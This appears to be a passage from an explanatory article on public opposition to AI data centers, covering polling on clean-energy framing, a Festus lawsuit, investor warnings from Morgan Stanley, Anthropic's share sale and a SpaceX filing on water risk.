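Opinion does shift when pollsters change the kind of data center they describe, as Climate Power did when it compared fossil fuels with clean energy. But a poll question presents the clean energy as a fact, while people may not believe a company's promise of it. An experiment could test whether this difference matters by telling some voters that a data center will use no fresh water, and others that its developer has promised this. If only the first group became less opposed, the companies' main problem would be trust.

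In Festus, CRG's smaller design didn't end the residents' lawsuit. By then the dispute was also about how the council had made its decision, which a better cooling system couldn't address.

### The investors' warnings

In a note on market risks connected with the midterms, Morgan Stanley described public pushback as an emerging "binding constraint." A constraint is binding when it is the one limiting growth, so that more money or more chips would not help. Opposition was already binding for developers who lost their sites, but not for the industry as a whole in the first half of 2026, when construction set a record.

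Despite the loss of confidence that Jefferies reported, investors bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares when it went public, according to the Associated Press. A bank's clients could be nervous about a particular data center and still want shares in the company that rents it.

In early June, SpaceX, which owns xAI, amended the filing for its share sale to warn investors that access to water could be a problem for its data centers, Gizmodo reports. Companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the addition doesn't show how likely SpaceX thought a shortage was.
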